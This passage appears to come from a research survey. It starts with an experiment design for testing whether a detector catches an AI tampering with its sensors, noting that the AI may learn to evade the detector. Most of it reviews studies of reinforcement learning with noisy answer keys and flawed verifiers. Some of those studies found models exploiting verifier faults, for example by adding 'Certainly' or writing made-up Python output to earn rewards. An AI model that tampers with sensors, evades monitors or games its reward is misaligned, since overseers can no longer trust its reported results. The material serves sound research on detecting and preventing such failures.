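To test whether tampering detection works, researchers need a record of the truth that the AI can neither see nor alter. In a simulation, the program can store the true water level in a file that it never gives to the AI or the detector. In a physical trial, a scale under the tank could record the tank's weight on a device with no network connection.

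The researchers would train an AI on the ordinary sensors, in a contained setting where it has real opportunities to tamper with them. This would replace Roger and colleagues' fixed examples with tampering the AI found by itself. At intervals, the researchers would open the sealed record and count how often the sensors showed a good result when the real one was bad, how many of those cases the detector caught, and how many real successes it wrongly flagged.

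They would then penalise the AI whenever the detector flagged it, and continue training. Suppose that before this step, 100 of 1,000 apparent successes are fake and the detector flags 90 of them. Afterwards, it flags only 9 fakes. The AI may now fake only 10 results, in which case the detector still catches 90% of fakes and the penalty has worked. Or the AI may still fake 100 but have learned to avoid the detector, which now misses 91. They can tell which happened only by checking the sealed record.

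The trial should also include sensors and forms of tampering that were absent when the researchers built the detector. If researchers use the sealed record to improve the detector, they need a new record for the next trial, since they will have adjusted the detector to the old cases. A detector that fails in a simulated tank, where every sensor is listed and the true state is recorded, shouldn't be trusted in a waterworks. One that succeeds in the simulation may still fail in a waterworks, because the AI has more ways to affect its sensors there.

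## Can a model learn well from a source that is partly wrong?

Developers train models on answer keys that contain errors, because checking every entry would cost too much. If a model still learns well from such a key, treating the key as correct does little harm in training. Otherwise, developers have to repair the key first or let something else override it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to conflict, largely because they tested different kinds of error.

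The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a verifier compares each one with an answer key and gives it a reward of 1 if it matches or 0 if it doesn't. In a common version called GRPO, an answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

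If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### Why an unreliable verifier can still teach

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the verifier makes random mistakes. The result depends on two rates. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of right answers that pass, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that pass. Their difference is

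*J* = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a *J* of 0. A verifier that passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Let *p* be the share of the model's answers to a question that are wrong. The average reward is then

*q* = (1 − *p*) × TPR + *p* × FPR = TPR − *Jp*,

and the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is *σ* = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Subtracting the average and dividing by *σ* gives the average advantage of each kind of answer:

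- for a right answer, (TPR − *q*) ÷ *σ* = *Jp* ÷ *σ*;
- for a wrong answer, (FPR − *q*) ÷ *σ* = −*J*(1 − *p*) ÷ *σ*.

The gap between them is *J* ÷ *σ*. To find the speed of learning, Rad and colleagues assume that a single adjustable number *z* in the model controls *p*, through *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). An average training step changes *z* in proportion to −*p*(1 − *p*) × *J* ÷ *σ*, and a small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Together these give

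rate of change of *p* = −*η* × (*J* ÷ *σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* sets the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the model gives both right and wrong answers. So the share of wrong answers shrinks if *J* is above zero, stays put if *J* is zero, and grows if *J* is below zero. As long as *J* is above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. For example, when 60% of answers are wrong, a verifier with 20% false negatives and 10% false positives teaches about 71% as fast as a perfect one.

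To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran each program through its tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of them.

| *J* | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that failed | Solved after training |
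|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change was as predicted, and performance collapsed as soon as *J* fell below zero. But the experiment can't confirm that noise doesn't affect where training ends up. It stopped after 1,410 steps, when the model trained with a *J* of 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one trained with a perfect verifier.

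The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. The formula implies the same for early training. On a question where 87% of answers are wrong, *J* ÷ *σ* is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives but 0.68 if all are false positives. Rad and colleagues link the difference to a result about late training, but that result implies the opposite, since wrong answers disappear faster in the long run when the verifier has no false negatives.

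Many developers also penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiment, but they show that with it, the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on *J*, so noise then does affect the final result.

### A question with the wrong key

The formula applies to one question at a time, whereas an error rate for a whole key is an average over its questions. If the key is wrong on a question, right answers never pass, so TPR is zero. If a quarter of the model's wrong answers match the key, FPR is 0.25 and *J* is −0.25, so training pushes the model towards the error. As more of the wrong answers match the key, FPR rises towards 1 and *J* falls towards −1.

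If 5 of 100 questions have keys like this and the other 95 are perfect, the average *J* is 0.94. A developer who looked only at the average would expect slightly slower learning, but on those five questions training rewards the model for giving a false answer.

A wrong key does this only if the model sometimes gives the key's answer. Otherwise no answer passes, *J* is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested both cases by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. They replaced some keys with text that the model was unlikely to produce, or with wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8 before training.

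| Share of keys that are wrong | Model is unlikely to give the key's answer | Model has given the key's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% of the answer keys wrong, 80 correct ones were enough to raise the model's score by 11 points, provided the wrong keys were answers the model could not produce itself. When the wrong keys were the model's own errors, it ended up worse than it started.

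Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, saw a similar difference in a model that reads images. They trained it with every label wrong. Its accuracy at locating items on a screen barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.0%, probably because its answers rarely matched the wrong boxes, which were placed at random. Its accuracy at naming pet breeds fell from 59.2% to 54.7%. There were only 37 breeds to choose from, so its answers could match the wrong labels much more easily.

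The formula leaves out the effect that questions have on each other. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, half the keys were wrong. Early in training, the model's most common answers improved about as much on the questions with wrong keys as on the rest, though they later fell behind on the questions with wrong keys. Working that a model learns from correct keys can carry over to questions with wrong ones, which counteracts some of the harm.

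### How many wrong keys a model can tolerate

This carry-over may explain the most optimistic result. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced keys with the model's most common wrong answer, which should be the most misleading choice. With up to 30% of the keys replaced, most of the models did nearly as well as with correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70%. But at 50%, Qwen got worse on graph problems, such as finding the largest island on a map, and Llama got worse in mathematics and science.

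Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had already learned. Qwen had trained on a lot of mathematics and much less material about graphs. Llama earned almost the same rewards in mathematics however many keys were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the answers. Its written working also supported its final answers less often than Qwen's. After they trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text and then on examples of worked reasoning, it improved even with 70% of the keys wrong.

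The Qwen results need some caution because one Qwen mathematics model had probably already seen MATH-500, a standard test. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies published in October, reports that this model could complete 54.6% of the test's problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Even random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Rahman and colleagues also used several other tests, so familiarity with this one is unlikely to explain their whole result.

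Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They re-examined an earlier data set whose keys were all supposed to be wrong and found that 16.4% were right, because some problems had more than one valid answer and some keys gave the correct answer in a different form. They removed the correct keys and trained a Qwen mathematics model on the rest. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained with correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

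They blame what they call a confirmation bias loop. The wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, so it matched them easily, earned high rewards and soon stopped trying other answers. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a serious loss. In Zhu and Kang's tests, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A model can lose several points compared with clean training and still score well above where it started, so researchers may differ on whether to call that result robust or destructive.

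How well a model learns from a partly wrong source depends partly on the kind of error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. When they did this 20% of the time, the average score stayed within 1 point of the score from training without reversals, although the loss could be as large as 2.9 points given the uncertainty. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% it was substantial.

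Reversing every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *r*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*r* times the correct one, so when *r* is 30%, the model still gets 40% of the correct signal. However, Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up. A problem with a reversed verdict would usually get a correct one the next time, so the errors averaged out. Errors from a wrong answer key don't average out, because the key is wrong every time the problem comes up.

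Even random errors can do more damage than *J* predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when a program flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions. *J* was 0.4, which should only have slowed the model's learning.

### Errors that a model can learn to use

In the experiments with random flips, the error rates stay fixed. Many real verifiers instead make mistakes that depend on how an answer looks, and a model can learn to cause or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect verifier and gave it one fault at a time:

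- **It rejected right answers in a common format.** The model switched to another format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect verifier.
- **It passed wrong answers that were close to the right one.** Within about 50 steps nearly all the model's wrong answers passed, and it stopped improving.
- **It passed anything containing the word "Certainly".** The model started its answers with the word, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier.
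- **It passed anything containing the word "python".** Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

*J* cannot explain the last result. Right answers always passed, so *J* never fell below zero, yet accuracy collapsed. The derivation only sorts answers into right and wrong, but training also changes how a model approaches a problem. An ordinary worked solution earned a reward only if its answer was right, while an answer written as Python code always earned one, so training favoured code. The model could not run the code and made up its output. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because the model could add the word and still work out the answer.

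The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of collapse. Egashira and colleagues found that a model can collapse even if the verifier passes very few wrong answers at the start, because training makes those wrong answers more common. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the real verifier was a language model that tended to pass answers opening with stock phrases. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

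### Where verifiers go wrong

Gupta and Joshi trace verifier errors to four places:

- **The key.** It can be wrong, or list only one of several valid answers.
- **The reading of the answer.** Software has to find the final answer in the text and put it in a standard form. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of correct answers written in different ways.
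- **The comparison.** Rules that match answers mostly reject too many, while language models acting as judges mostly accept too many. On MATH-500, a rule-based verifier had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. That gives a *J* of 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model.
- **Access.** A model that can edit the verifier can pass itself.

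*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 of the disputed answers found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, whereas the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as writing a range as an interval or as an inequality.

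These errors slow training most at the start. The verifier rejected every answer to about half of the questions, while the language models rejected every answer to only 35%. So for about 15% of the questions, the model had produced a right answer but received no reward, and it learned nothing from them.

### Remedies

The table lists remedies that have worked in training experiments. Most researchers tested theirs against only one kind of error.

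| Remedy | Errors it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the rewards for known error rates | Random errors, and rejections due to format | Doesn't help with wrong keys |
| Send rejected answers to a second verifier | Right answers in an unexpected form | The second verifier may pass wrong answers |
| Recheck the keys | Wrong keys | Covers only the keys that somebody rechecks |
| Replace doubtful keys with the model's own answer | Wrong keys | Can write the model's mistakes into the key |
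| Train a judge on phrases that fool it | Undeserved passes for those phrases | New phrases still fool it 9% to 31% of the time |
| Use a perfect verifier for some of the steps | Errors that the model has learned to cause | Preventing collapse took one every second step |

Adjusting the rewards is the simplest remedy mathematically. The program replaces each reward *r* with (*r* − FPR) ÷ *J*. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. The average reward is then exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier. The program has to make this adjustment after GRPO compares rewards within the group, because the comparison would otherwise cancel it. The adjusted rewards also become erratic as *J* approaches zero.

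The adjustment assumes that the same error rates apply to every question. When a question's key is wrong, a right answer still gets −0.14 every time, and the wrong answer in the key gets 1.29. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction with the true error rates, but it brought no consistent improvement. Four other changes meant to make training more stable did no better.

Xu and colleagues' second verifier is a small language model that checks only the answers the rules reject. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% and added 6% overhead to training. Nearly all of the gain came from a test whose answers are hard to verify, and the score fell slightly on one of the other three.

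Yang and colleagues let the model correct the answer keys during training. After an initial period, their program replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more common and was also usually the most common in earlier rounds. With half the keys wrong, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the wrong keys were answers the model could not produce, and from 35.5 to 41.9 when they were the model's own errors. More than 90% of the answers the program selected were right.

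This remedy relies on the model being right more often than the keys it replaces. When 90% of the keys were the model's own errors, the score rose only from 21.7 to 25.1, about where it had been before training. If the model grows more confident in a mistake, that mistake meets both conditions for changing the key, so the program would write it into the key. Having an expert recheck the proposed changes would reduce that risk.

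### What would settle the disagreement

Most of these studies added errors artificially, so they can't show how much harm the errors in a real answer key do. Zhu and Kang came closest to measuring this. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found mistakes made by human annotators in 372 of them. On a test that others had already corrected, five models scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on corrected ones.

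This shows that real errors are costly, but not whether they are worse than random ones. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same examples in four versions:

- the corrected keys;
- the original keys, with their real errors;
- the corrected keys, with verdicts flipped at random each time so that the average *J* matches that of the original keys;
- the corrected keys, with as many of them wrong as in the original, but replaced by unrelated wrong answers.

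If the real errors harm the trained model more than the random flips do, a key's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is fit for training. If they also do more harm than the unrelated wrong answers, the harm comes mainly from mistakes the model is inclined to make. The researchers should also count how often the trained model repeats the original key's errors, because its overall score could rise while those errors become more common.

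A similar comparison could test verifiers. Researchers would train a model with an ordinary verifier and also record the verdicts of a much more accurate one, without using those verdicts as rewards. This would show whether the ordinary verifier's false positives increase as the model learns.

Both experiments need several model families and tests newer than the models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The answer keys take the most work, but a few hundred in each field may be enough. Zhu and Kang's team corrected its 600 examples by hand.
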